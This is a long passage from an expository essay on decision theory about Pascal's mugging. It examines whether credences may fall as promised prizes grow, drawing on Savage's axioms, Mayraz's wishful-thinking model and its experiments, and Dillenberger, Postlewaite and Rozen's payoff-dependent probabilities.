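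Arnauld does find a reason to expect overestimates. If Pascal is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, his errors don't cancel when averaged. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle figure. This can justify scaling down an estimate, although a surprisingly low estimate should still go up. Either way the correction is finite, so a mugger can still outweigh it with a large enough offer.

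In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and warns of a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save everyone by buying him a pint. The mugger doesn't promise to provide the reward himself. Pascal's credence in the plague is one in a billion, and his credence in the rest of the story, if there is a plague, is one in a million.

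The mugger cites published research suggesting that ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth, which makes the pint worth ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out early, but the pint would still be worth a tenth of a life in expectation.

The rarity of large fortunes is little help to this Pascal, since nobody's wealth is relevant to his case. His doubts are about secret organisations and breweries with unpaid bills, and Balfour gives no argument that these doubts should grow with the number of future people. Pascal could suspect that liars prefer stories with high stakes, in which case high stakes would again be evidence against the story. But if he thought a plague less likely simply because more would be lost, he would be letting his values determine his beliefs about epidemics.

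### The same event with a larger prize

To test whether Pascal's credence depends on the prize itself, we need to change the prize without changing the event. We can do this if someone other than the mugger pays.

Suppose the mugger has promised to bring Pascal 100 livres by noon tomorrow. A notary sells tickets that pay a prize if the mugger keeps his promise. The notary has already locked the prize money in a strongbox, and the mugger knows nothing about the tickets. Pascal can choose one of these tickets or a ticket that pays the same prize if he draws the only black ball from an urn of 2,000. His credence that the mugger will keep his promise is 1 in 1,000, so he prefers the notary's ticket when the prize is 1 livre. P4 requires him to still prefer it when the prize is 20,000 livres.

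If he switches to the urn, he is in the same position as the man who bet on Rovers for £10 and on the red card for £1 million, and no fixed probability function fits his choices. He can't justify the switch by doubting that the mugger has the money, because the mugger owes 100 livres either way. People may well think like this, as they do in the economist Guy Mayraz's model of wishful thinking, but then they violate P4.

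The details of the story prevent the size of the prize from being evidence. If the mugger knew about the tickets, he might demand a share of the 20,000 livres in return for keeping his word, or the notary might bribe him to break it. If the strongbox might be empty, the ticket would be a bet on both the mugger and the notary, and a large prize might make Pascal trust the notary less. In each case, Pascal would learn something about the world from the size of the prize, and P4 would allow him to change his credence.

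Pascal might try to avoid violating P4 by treating "the mugger pays while I stand to win 1 livre" and "the mugger pays while I stand to win 20,000" as different events. If he could do this whenever he liked, P4 would never apply to anyone. Defining events this way also conflicts with Savage's separation of states from acts, because Savage asks Pascal to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that gives him 1 livre in a state where, by definition, he stands to win 20,000.

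### When the prize changes the chance

A prize can also change what happens. An owner who has insured a house for more than it is worth may take less care with candles, or even set the house on fire. Economists call this moral hazard. In Baccelli's *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019), the person betting can influence the events she bets on through actions that an observer cannot see. The bet affects the event only by giving her a reason to take those actions.

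In Baccelli's example, a manager decides whether to promote her employee, and she chooses whichever outcome wins her $100. Baccelli shows that an observer can describe at least some such cases within Savage's framework, although many decision theorists have held that they fall outside it.

In the simplest version, the manager loses no utility by influencing events. For each bet, she chooses the action that gives it the highest expected utility. She ranks events by the highest probability her actions could give them, and this probability doesn't depend on the prize, so she satisfies P4. Yet the probability that her employee is promoted may be 1 if she bets on the promotion and 0 if she bets against it. Theorists often read P4 as requiring an event's probability to be independent of its payoff, and this example shows that the reading is too strong.

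P2 is a different matter. Suppose the manager also bets on whether a stranger's employee will be promoted, which she can't influence and considers as likely as not. She must choose between *f* and *g*, and then between *f′* and *g′*:

| Bet | Both promoted | Only the stranger's employee | Only her own employee | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 |
| *g* | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 |
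| *f′* | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| *g′* | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 |

With *f*, she promotes her employee and gets an even chance of $50 or $40. With *g*, she does best to refuse the promotion, which gives her an even chance of $50 or $30. So she prefers *f*. In the second pair, she does best to choose *g′* and refuse the promotion, for an even chance of $50 or $100. But the two pairs differ only in what the bets pay if the stranger's employee is not promoted, and within each pair both bets pay the same in that case. P2 therefore requires her to make the same choice both times.

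She can also violate P3. If she wins $100 when her employee isn't promoted, she doesn't care whether she gets $50 or nothing if he is promoted, because she will make sure he isn't.

If exerting influence lowers her utility, the manager can violate P4 as well. Baccelli supposes that she loses 20 units of utility by making the promotion certain, and proportionally less by making it only probable. A bet that pays 100 units if her employee is promoted, and 0 otherwise, is worth 80 to her after she subtracts the 20. The same bet on the stranger's employee is worth 50, so she bets on her own. If the bet pays 50 for a promotion and 40 otherwise, the promotion would gain her only 10 units, less than the 20 she would lose by ensuring it, so she doesn't intervene. A bet on her own employee is then worth 40, and one on the stranger's employee 45, so she bets on the stranger's.

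Her choices resemble those of a person whose credence changes with the prize, but she has an excellent reason to think the promotion more likely when more is at stake, because she will arrange it. She uses her influence in her own favour, so a larger prize makes her more likely to win. Pascal's credence falls as the prize grows, so his own influence can't explain it.

### A prior built from a utility function

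The remaining possibility is that Pascal's utility function determines his prior, the credences he has before he gets any evidence. He could weight each state by its plausibility alone, divide each weight by one plus the value of what the mugger would deliver in that state, and rescale the results to add up to 1. He would therefore start with very low probabilities for promises of wonderful things.

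As long as Pascal's values stay the same, this gives him a single ordinary probability function. He can use it for every bet, including the notary's tickets, and his credence in the mugger's promise will not change with the prize. He need not violate any of P1 to P6, including P4, though P7 is still a problem because his utility is unbounded. Savage derives utility after probability, but that is only the order of measurement.

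One technical difficulty is that utility has no natural unit. Suppose Ada would value 999 opera performances at 999 wallets, and the plausibility weight of the mugger's promise to provide them is 1 in 1,000. Dividing by 1,000 gives her a credence of about 1 in a million. If she measured utility in hundredths of a wallet, the performances would be worth 99,900 units and her credence would be about 1 in 100 million, even though only the scale has changed. So the rule has to include a standard of value, such as one wallet, and her beliefs about the mugger will depend on which standard she picks.

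A more serious problem arises when Ben, who has no interest in opera, hears the same promise and knows everything Ada knows about the mugger. The performances are worth nothing to him, so his credence stays at 1 in 1,000, a thousand times hers. Suppose Ada sells him a 50p ticket that pays £1,000 if the mugger delivers. Ben would value the ticket at £1, while Ada's expected payout would be a tenth of a penny. They disagree about how likely the performances are only because Ada likes opera.

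Savage allows people with the same evidence to have different credences, so neither has made a mistake by his standards. The objection has to come from a further norm, that a reason for believing something should bear on whether it is true, rather than be a practical reason for having the belief. Ada's love of opera doesn't seem to bear on whether the mugger can hire an orchestra.

How much Ada values the payoff could affect her credence indirectly. Con artists find out what people want and promise it to them, so Ada might reason that an offer so well suited to her is probably a trick. But Ben should be equally suspicious once he knows her tastes. If the size of the promise matters only as evidence, the two should come to agree about the mugger when they share what they know and weigh it in the same way, whereas sharing information will not remove a difference that comes from a value-based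 prior.

Now suppose Ben wakes up the next morning loving opera as much as Ada does. He has learned nothing about the mugger, who made his promise the day before and couldn't have foreseen this. If Ben recalculates his prior from his new values, his credence falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. A bookmaker who knew about the change in advance could sell him the £1,000 ticket for 90p in the evening and buy it back for a penny in the morning. Both trades would look good to Ben at the time, and he would lose 89p whatever the mugger did. Savage's axioms do not rule this out, because they constrain only preferences held at a single time.

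Threats raise the question of whether losses should lower a prior as gains do. If only gains lower it, Ada will dismiss a promise of 999 units but still give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a threat to make her 999 units worse off, and a mugger who knows this will use threats. To resist both, she has to divide the prior by the size of the stake, whether it is a gain or a loss. If she relies on evidence instead, she doesn't need this rule and has no reason to expect promises and threats to be equally believable. Burning down a town is easier than building one, so she may reasonably find the threat more believable than a promise of the same size. Ben can agree with her even if he has never been to the town.

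### Is finite expected utility a good enough reason?

A natural objection is that the only reason to choose a value-based prior is to avoid paying muggers or to stop expected utilities becoming infinite. Hiller and Hasan make a similar complaint about credences that fall as the payoff rises. Their Pascal says that his credence in a promise of *x* happy days is 1 divided by 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger asks him to calculate the value of handing over his wallet before he knows the promise, and Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of *x* days is 1 in 2*ˣ*. The total expected value is tiny, so he keeps the wallet.

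The mugger's Boss then says that whenever he was going to promise *x* days, 2*ˣ* colleagues will silently promise the same. The extra colleagues cancel out the small chance of a large promise, so each possible *x* adds *x* / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)) days to the total. This amount approaches a millionth of a day as *x* grows, and there are infinitely many values of *x*, so the total is infinite. Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story about the colleagues is so unlikely, but it stays infinite. A credence that shrinks in proportion to the reward therefore protects him against each offer separately, but not always against an infinite range of possible offers.

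Pascal replaces the *x* in his formula with 2*ˣ*, which makes the total finite again. The mugger asks what reason Pascal has for using the new formula, other than that it lets him refuse. Pascal admits that he has none.

A value-based prior does better on this point. If Pascal had divided by the *total* value at stake, he would have counted the colleagues' rewards automatically. When the total reward is 2*ˣ* × *x* days, his credence would be inversely proportional to it, and the sum would stay finite because that promise has a 1 in 2*ˣ* chance of being made. He could have announced the rule at the start and kept to it, but he would still have to explain why it is a good guide to what muggers will do.

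Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can refuse without any such rule. On their view, his choice should depend on how much more likely the happy days are if he pays than if he doesn't. Some other magician might reward him for keeping his wallet, and he has no reason to consider this less likely, so the two possibilities cancel. Against arguments of this kind, Balfour's mugger says that being able to tell an equally strange story about each option doesn't make the stories equally probable, and that when the stakes are large enough, the slightest difference in probability decides the matter. Hiller and Hasan reply, in effect, that Pascal has no grounds for thinking the difference favours paying. That may be fair for an invented magician, but it is less convincing if Pascal has even weak evidence for one side.

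A better defence of the value-based prior is that it lets Pascal make decisions. If every option has an infinite or undefined expected utility, he can't use expected utility to make everyday choices or to decide whether to pay the mugger. He needs some prior, and neither evidence nor Savage's axioms determine which one, so he may as well choose one that lets him compare his options.

Doubting strangers' promises does not help Pascal with the St. Petersburg gamble, where a fair coin fixes the chances, unless he doubts the offer itself. Hiller and Hasan quote the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's remark that anyone who offers this gamble is lying, since nobody has a large enough bank. But that is evidence about how much money people have, and Ben has as much reason to accept it as Ada does.

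## Beliefs that shift with the prize

If Pascal switches from the notary's ticket to the urn when the prize rises, no fixed probability function fits his choices, but a rule for how his credence changes with the prize could still make them predictable. Guy Mayraz proposed such a rule in *Priors and Desires* (2008). He wanted to describe wishful thinkers and pessimists, not to advise them, and he did not design the model for Pascal's mugging. But his pessimist thinks a larger prize is less likely, and the model is precise enough to predict her choices.

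### The rule

Mayraz starts with the credences a person would have if only evidence influenced her, and calls them undistorted. Let *p*(*A*) be her undistorted credence in an event *A*. If she has a particular act in mind, that act gives her a payoff in each state, measured in utility, and her actual credence π(*A*) may then differ from *p*(*A*). Mayraz makes five assumptions about the difference:

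1. Only payoffs matter, not what the states are called. If two events have the same undistorted credence, swapping their payoffs swaps their actual credences.
2. Payoffs outside an event do not affect the relative credences of the possibilities inside it.
3. Payoffs never turn a credence of zero into a positive one, or the reverse.
4. A small change in a payoff changes credences only slightly.
5. Adding the same amount to the payoff in every state changes no credence.

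He proved that these assumptions hold exactly when there is a number ψ (the Greek letter psi) such that, for any events *A* and *B* with positive credence and payoffs *a* and *b*,

ln(π(*B*)/π(*A*)) = ln(*p*(*B*)/*p*(*A*)) + ψ(*b* − *a*).

The ratio *p*(*B*)/*p*(*A*) is the odds of *B* over *A*, and ln is the natural logarithm. So a person's log odds are the undistorted log odds plus ψ times the difference in payoff. An optimist has a ψ above 0 and leans towards the event that would make her better off, while a pessimist has a ψ below 0 and leans towards the event that would make her worse off. If ψ is 0, payoffs don't affect a person's odds.

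The rule multiplies the undistorted odds by *e* to the power of ψ(*b* − *a*). The exponential comes from the fifth assumption, which makes the step from a payoff of 0 to 1 equivalent to the step from 1 to 2, so each step must multiply the odds by the same factor. Mayraz expected this assumption to be the most controversial. A much weaker assumption gives nearly the same rule, with ψ(*v*(*b*) − *v*(*a*)) in place of ψ(*b* − *a*), where *v* is some function that rises with the payoff.

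The rule has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the payoff in place of evidence. An optimist who learns that she would gain from rain revises her credence in rain as if she had seen a cloud. Real evidence limits the effect. With ψ = 1 and a prize of 1, an undistorted credence of 0.5 rises to 0.73, while one of 0.99 rises only to 0.996.

### A larger prize can make a bet worse

Suppose a pessimist with ψ = −1 considers a bet on an event whose undistorted credence is 1/2. She gets nothing if the event doesn't happen. If the prize is 1, her odds on winning are *e*⁻¹, or about 0.368, so her credence that she will win is 0.368/1.368, or about 0.269.

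| Prize | Credence in winning | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

The value of the bet peaks at a prize of about 1.28 and then falls towards zero. She values the bet that pays 2 less than the bet that pays 1, even though the first pays more if the event happens and never pays less.

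Letting probabilities depend on payoffs breaks a principle called first-order stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one bet should be worth more than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching at least one. Mayraz gives the example of an optimistic criminal who expects to avoid prison. A longer sentence gives him more reason to want to avoid capture, so he thinks capture less likely, and crime may look better to him. With ψ = 1 and an even chance of capture, his expected loss is 0.269 from a penalty of 1 but only 0.238 from a penalty of 2. Better policing, by contrast, always makes crime look worse because it raises the chance of capture.

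Pascal needs a credence that falls at least in proportion to the promised reward, but an exponential falls far faster than that, which causes the dominance failure. If *v*(*x*) = ln(1 + *x*) in the variant of the rule and ψ stays at −1, a prize of *x* divides the odds by 1 + *x*. The bet that pays 1 is then worth 1/3, and the bet that pays 2 is worth 1/2. The value keeps rising with the prize but never reaches 1. So a credence can depend on the payoff without making a bet worth less when its prize improves, and some payoff-dependent probabilities even fit preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms.

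### Choosing when the choice moves the credences

A person's credences depend on the act she has in mind, but she also needs credences to choose an act. Mayraz deals with this circularity by assuming that settling on an act fixes her credences. She then uses those credences to judge every act open to her. Her choice is stable if no alternative looks better by them.

In his example, a picnic has a payoff of 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, while staying at home has a payoff of 0.5 whatever the weather. The optimist's undistorted credence in sunshine is 1/3, and under her ψ one unit of payoff multiplies the odds by 4. The pessimist's undistorted credence is 2/3, and one unit of payoff divides the odds by 4.

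| Person | Resolves on | Credence in sunshine | Value of the picnic | Value of home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | picnic | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Optimist | home | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Pessimist | picnic | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Pessimist | home | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The optimist can settle on either plan, because she expects sunshine if she decides on the picnic and doesn't if she decides to stay at home. The pessimist can't settle on either, because she expects rain once she decides to go and good weather once she decides to stay.

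Tossing a coin doesn't help the pessimist much. While the coin is in the air, her stake in the weather is half as large, her credence in sunshine is 1/2, and she is indifferent between the two plans. But if the coin lands on the picnic, she has a full stake in the weather again and no longer wants to go. She would have to let someone else make a decision she couldn't reverse. Mayraz notes that indecision is a symptom of depression and quotes a clinical description of patients who turn against each option as they consider it. He also proves that an optimist always has at least one stable choice from a finite set of acts.

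It might not be a good choice, though. Suppose an optimist with ψ = 1 can bet on one of two unrelated events for the same prize of 1, and her undistorted credences are 0.4 and 0.5. If she decides to bet on the less likely event, her credence in it rises to 0.64 while her credence in the other stays at 0.5, so she sticks with the worse bet.

The pessimist with ψ = −1 chooses the larger prize when she compares the two bets in the earlier table directly. If she resolves on the bet that pays 1, her credence in winning is 0.269, which makes the bet that pays 2 worth 0.538 to her. The difficulty appears when the alternative to a bet is a certain 0.25. She can settle on the bet that pays 1, which she values at 0.269. If the prize rises to 2, she can't settle on either option. Once she resolves on the bet, it is worth only 0.238 to her. If she resolves on the certain 0.25 instead, she has no stake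 in the event, so her credence returns to 1/2 and the bet looks worth 1.

Pascal would have the same trouble with the mugger. Suppose his wallet is worth one happy day to him, the mugger promises 10,000 happy days, his undistorted credence that the mugger will deliver is 1 in 1,000, and his ψ is −0.001. If he resolves to pay, his credence falls to about 1 in 22 million and the promise is worth less than a thousandth of a day, so he wants to keep his wallet. If he resolves to keep it, nothing he cares about depends on the mugger's honesty, so his credence returns to 1 in 1,000. The promise is then worth ten days, and he wants to pay.

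Threats are worse for Pascal. If the mugger threatens to take away 10,000 happy days unless Pascal pays, and Pascal resolves to refuse, the same pessimism makes him about 96 per cent sure that the mugger will carry out the threat. So he pays, and this time his decision is stable.

Pascal can consistently refuse the promise if he evaluates each act using the credences that go with it, then picks the act with the highest value. Paying has almost no expected benefit and would cost him his wallet, so he keeps it. *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) cites several theories in which the probabilities used to evaluate an option depend on that option's own payoffs, including one that the economist John Hey published in 1984. In such theories, optimists tend to seek risk and pessimists tend to be cautious. But if a pessimist with ψ = −1 combined this method with the exponential rule, she would choose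 a bet that pays 1 over a bet that pays 2.

Mayraz instead revised the model so that a person's credences depend on the interests she already has when a choice comes up, not on the act she is considering. She judges all the options by one set of credences, so at that moment she follows ordinary expected utility theory. Neither the pessimist's indecision nor the optimist's two stable plans can arise. Pascal has no interest in the mugger's honesty before they meet, so he pays for the 10,000 days. He comes to think the promise worthless only afterwards, when he has something to lose.

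A bookmaker could exploit this change of mind as he could exploit Ben's new love of opera, except that here the sale itself causes the change. Suppose a pessimist with ψ = −1 has no stake in a match and gives the home side an even chance of winning. If a pound is one unit of payoff, she will pay 49p for a ticket that pays £1 if the home side wins. Once she owns the ticket, her credence in a home win is 0.269, so she will sell it back for 28p. She then has no stake, thinks the chance is even again, and is ready to buy another ticket.

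An optimist in the revised model takes too much risk instead. Mayraz describes an investor with logarithmic utility who can put part of her wealth into an asset that either doubles the money or loses it all. If her undistorted credence in success is 0.6, she invests 20 per cent, which is the right amount for that credence. With ψ = 1, owning the asset raises her credence to about 0.69, and she increases the investment to 38 per cent.

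The revised model also limits utility by assuming a best and a worst act. If there are infinitely many possible events, an optimist needs the upper limit. Without it, an optimist could face an act whose payoffs grow so fast from one event to the next that the better events take all the probability, contrary to the assumption that payoffs never reduce a positive credence to zero. By the same reasoning, a pessimist needs the lower limit.

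### News about payoffs

In both versions of the model, news about what a person stands to gain can change her credence in something unrelated. Mayraz changes the picnic example so that the picnic takes place if a sick friend recovers, and otherwise everyone stays at home. The optimist would, on the evidence alone, give a credence of 1/4 to each combination of illness or recovery with rain or sunshine. One unit of payoff again multiplies the odds by 4, so her actual credences are:

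| | Rain | Sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| Friend recovers | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Friend stays ill | 2/9 | 2/9 |

Her credence in rain is 1/3. If she hears that her friend has recovered, it falls to 1/5, and if she hears that he is still ill, it rises to 1/2. The friend's health has no effect on the weather, but it determines whether she cares about the weather. Her beliefs don't drift predictably, because 1/3 is the average of 1/5 and 1/2 weighted by her credences in recovery and illness. She updates by Bayes's rule, so any mistake was already in the table, where sunshine and recovery are positively correlated.

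If either of two successes would be enough, good news has the opposite effect. Suppose a salesperson needs one more sale for a promotion and has two prospects, each with an undistorted chance of 1/4. If she is an extreme optimist, she rules out failing with both and gives each prospect a credence of 4/7. When the first sale succeeds, her credence in the second drops to 1/4 because she no longer needs it.

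### Do people think this way?

Mayraz based the model on many psychological experiments. In one from 1992, William Klein and Ziva Kunda asked people to judge a player's ability in a history trivia game. As Mayraz reports, people who expected the player to be on their team rated him considerably higher than people who expected to play against him. This fits Mayraz's model, because a player's skill helps you only if he is on your team.

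Such findings often have other explanations. People preparing to argue one side of a case may remember the evidence for that side better, and a gambler who has just backed a horse may want to think well of his own judgement. To exclude these explanations, Mayraz (*Wishful Thinking*, 2011) showed 145 Oxford students twelve charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price, which would be between £4,000 and £16,000. In half the sessions the students were "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and in the other half they were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. In most sessions, each £1,000 of notional profit was worth £1 in real money. Everyone could also earn up to £1, £2 or £5 for accuracy, depending on the session.

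The farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average than the bakers, with a standard error of £123. This excludes 13 students who admitted shading their answers; including them reduces the gap to £390. If anything, the payments gave cautious students a reason to shade the other way, since a farmer who predicted a low price would receive the bonus when his wheat sold badly. The gap was also wider for charts that students found harder to predict (£635 against £269), as the model implies.

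Some economists think that people allow themselves pleasant beliefs when being wrong does them little harm. If so, a larger accuracy bonus should have narrowed the gap. The gap was £298 with the £1 bonus, £569 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus, and these differences could easily have arisen by chance. Whether the bias grows with the prize matters more for Pascal's case, but the experiment was inconclusive on this. When Mayraz halved the amount that depended on the price, the gap was £260 instead of £495, but only 26 students took part in those sessions, too few to rule out that the stakes made no difference.

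Later attempts have had mixed results. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2022 Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate Mayraz's result and found apparent pessimism instead. In 2019 Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and in 2021 Barron found no bias in how people updated their estimates of their chances of winning money. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people predict the outcomes they want, but found no such effect on their stated probabilities or confidence.

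Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier laboratory studies had found little because they offered prizes, and that fear might be a stronger motive. They ran five experiments with 1,714 participants in total. In each trial, participants saw one of two kinds of pattern and earned a bonus for identifying it correctly. One kind carried a one-in-three risk of a mild electric shock or, in most of the experiments, a loss of money. Participants' answers did not affect this risk, so they did best to report what they saw.

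In every experiment with shocks or losses, participants were significantly less accurate when the pattern on the screen was the threatening one. In the fifth experiment, with 600 participants, the researchers described the same sums of money either as losses or as gains. Participants again showed wishful thinking for losses but leaned towards pessimism for gains.

Raising the accuracy bonus by a factor of up to 200 did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. In the fourth, participants could look at the patterns for as long as they liked, and a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking only among those who looked more carefully. Larger losses made people report more anxiety but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking.

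These results are weak support for a credence that falls as the prize grows, although pessimism about gains resembles Pascal's reaction to the mugger. They suggest that having something at stake can bias a judgement, and that the direction of the bias differs between gains and losses, whereas Mayraz's rule gives each person one ψ for both. They do not show that a larger stake produces a larger bias. In their literature review in *Economic Models of Optimism*, Caballero and López-Pérez similarly distinguish the abundant evidence that preferences shape beliefs from the support for the economic models' most specific predictions.

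Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, describes the earlier evidence that people overestimate the chances of desirable events as weak and controversial, but the evidence that they bet more heavily on those events as strong. In two experiments with laboratory markets, he found that heavy betting by some traders distorted the beliefs of others, who thought the bettors were better informed than they were. Forsythe et al. (1999) reproduced in a laboratory market an effect resembling wishful thinking that had been seen in markets where people trade on election results. Savage infers probabilities from bets, so under his method someone who bets on her favourite candidate out of loyalty may appear to expect him to win.

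Experiments like these cannot settle whether it is rational to let a credence depend on a prize. A student who played a farmer and learns that farmers predict higher prices than bakers can still ask whether her role gave her any information about wheat. Mayraz treats the distortion as an imperfection in how people form beliefs, which can leave an investor worse off than if she had never had access to the asset. Even if the experiments had found no bias, Pascal could still argue that he ought to assign lower probabilities to larger prizes, but he would need a reason other than what people actually do.

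## The same choices in Savage's theory

A person can satisfy all of Savage's axioms even if her credence in an event falls every time the prize on it rises. In *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility*, Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen (2017) proved that preferences that satisfy the axioms always have representations other than Savage's, in which the probabilities used to calculate an act's expected utility depend on what the act pays. So an agent whose credences fall as prizes rise and an agent with bounded utility can agree on every choice in Savage's theory, not only on a single offer from a stranger.

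### Rainfall in Ghana

In a manuscript of the same paper, Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen (2016) describe a man considering gambles on whether northern or southern Ghana will get more rain tomorrow. If he wins $100 either way, he gives the north a probability of 0.5. If he wins $1,000 for the north and still $100 for the south, he says 0.4, and if he wins $10,000 for the north, he says 0.2. Asked how one event can have three probabilities, he replies that random outcomes tend to go badly for him. He calculates each gamble's expected utility using his probabilities for that gamble, then picks the one with the highest expected utility.

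The example doesn't give his utilities, so suppose they are 0 for $100, 0.5 for $1,000 and 3 for $10,000. We can compare him with a second man, who always gives the north a probability of 0.5 and whose utilities for the same sums are 0, 1/3 and 3/4.

| North pays | First man: credence × utility | Value | Second man: credence × utility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.5 × 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 | 0 |
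| $1,000 | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 1/3 | 0.167 |
| $10,000 | 0.2 × 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 3/4 | 0.375 |

The two men value the gambles differently but rank them the same way, and they also agree when one option is certain. A sure $1,000 has a utility of 0.5 for the first man and 1/3 for the second, so both would give it up for the $10,000 gamble and neither would give it up for the $1,000 gamble. If *v* is the second man's value for any of these options, the first man's value is *v*/(1 − *v*), which increases with *v*.

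### Deriving the credences

The general construction starts from Savage's representation. With two states, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be a person's ordinary probabilities and *u* her ordinary utility function. An act that pays *x*₁ in the first state and *x*₂ in the second has expected utility

*v* = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂).

If *f* is an increasing function, *f*(*v*) ranks all acts as *v* does. Dillenberger and his co-authors ask whether *f*(*v*) is an expected utility for some new utility function and new probabilities.

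An act that pays *x* in both states leaves no choice about the new utility function. Its ordinary value is *u*(*x*), so its new value is *f*(*u*(*x*)), and the probabilities make no difference because the outcome is the same either way. The new utility of *x* must therefore be *f*(*u*(*x*)). For any other act, the new probability *P*₁ of the first state has to satisfy

*f*(*v*) = *P*₁*f*(*u*(*x*₁)) + (1 − *P*₁)*f*(*u*(*x*₂)),

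and solving for *P*₁ gives

*P*₁ = [*f*(*v*) − *f*(*u*(*x*₂))] / [*f*(*u*(*x*₁)) − *f*(*u*(*x*₂))].

*v* lies between *u*(*x*₁) and *u*(*x*₂) because it is an average of them, so *P*₁ lies between 0 and 1. As the two outcomes become equally good, *P*₁ approaches *p*₁, so a person with nothing at stake reports her ordinary probability.

Whether she is a pessimist depends on the shape of *f*. A convex function gets steeper as it rises, so it stretches the top of the utility scale more than the bottom. If her credences stayed the same, the stretched scale would make gambles look better to her. A lower credence in the better outcome cancels this exactly. By Jensen's inequality, if *f* is convex, *f*(*v*) is no greater than *p*₁*f*(*u*(*x*₁)) + *p*₂*f*(*u*(*x*₂)), so *P*₁ is no greater than *p*₁ when the first state has the better outcome. A concave *f* compresses the top of the scale and makes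 her an optimist.

If *f* is convex, she gives the better outcome less than its ordinary probability, but her credence in it need not fall with every increase in the prize. Dillenberger and colleagues mention the convex function that equals 3*z*² − *z*³ up to *z* = 1 and 3*z* − 1 beyond it. If the two outcomes have equal ordinary probabilities and the worse one has an ordinary utility of 1/4, her credence in the better one is about 0.41 when its ordinary utility is 1, but 0.46 when it is 2. They prove that her credence does fall with every increase if *f*(*z*) = *z*ʳ with *r* greater than 1 and all utilities are positive.

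### The stranger's offer again

The bounded-utility agent who met the stranger had the utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) for *x* units of a good. Applying *f*(*z*) = *z*/(1 − *z*), which is convex between 0 and 1, turns this into *x*. The result is a falling-credence agent who values every unit equally and whose utility is unbounded.

If her credence that the stranger will pay is *p*, and she gets nothing otherwise, the promise is worth *v* = *px*/(1 + *x*) to her. The two-state formula then gives his credence:

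*P* = *p*/(1 + (1 − *p*)*x*).

For *p* = 1/1,000, this is 1 in (1,000 + 999*x*).

| Units promised | Her credence × utility | His credence | His credence × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 1 in 1,999 | 0.0005003 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 1 in 9,991 | 0.0009008 |
| 999 | 0.000999 | 1 in 999,001 | 0.000999999 |

So he gives a promise of 999 units a credence of about one in a million. His credence times the payoff never reaches *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1/999 here, so he keeps the wallet whatever the stranger promises if it is worth at least 1/999 of a unit. She does the same, because the utility of 1/999 of a unit is exactly 0.001, and no promise is worth that much to her. If the wallet is worth less than 1/999 of a unit, both hand it over once the promise is large enough, and the promise required is the same for both.

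P4 constrains a person's choices, not the credences he reports, so this agent can change his credence in an event because the prize on it has changed without violating P4. Pascal violated P4 when he switched from the notary's ticket to the urn at the larger prize. The new agent lowers his credence in both the mugger and the black ball. If one livre is one unit and his ordinary probabilities are 1 in 1,000 for the mugger and 1 in 2,000 for the black ball, then at a prize of 20,000 livres his credences are about 1 in 20 million and 1 in 40 million. He still prefers the notary's ticket, as he did at 1 livre.

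The drawback is that he must doubt the urn for the same reason he doubts the mugger. Someone who was suspicious only of muggers and accepted the urn's odds whatever the prize would switch. Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen (2012), an earlier version of the paper, uses a coin toss instead of rainfall, and the man in that example says that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads when heads pays $10,000.

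### More than two states

With two states, *f* determines the new probabilities. With three or more, the probabilities still have to add up to 1 and give the act the value *f*(*v*), but these are two equations in three or more unknowns, so they usually have many solutions. They always have at least one, because *f*(*v*) lies between the new utilities of the act's worst and best outcomes.

Suppose an act pays 0, 1 or 9 units with ordinary probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The bounded-utility agent values it at 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.35, so the falling-credence agent must value it at 0.35/0.65, or about 0.538. At least three rules get him there:

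| Rule | Credence in 0 units | Credence in 1 unit | Credence in 9 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move as little as possible from the ordinary probabilities | 0.634 | 0.344 | 0.022 |
| Mix the ordinary probabilities with certainty of the worst state | 0.892 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Divide each probability by 1 + payoff, then rescale | 0.769 | 0.192 | 0.038 |

The 2016 manuscript uses the rule in the first row and measures movement by ordinary geometric distance, while the 2012 version uses the rule in the second row. All three rules make the man a pessimist and produce the same choices.

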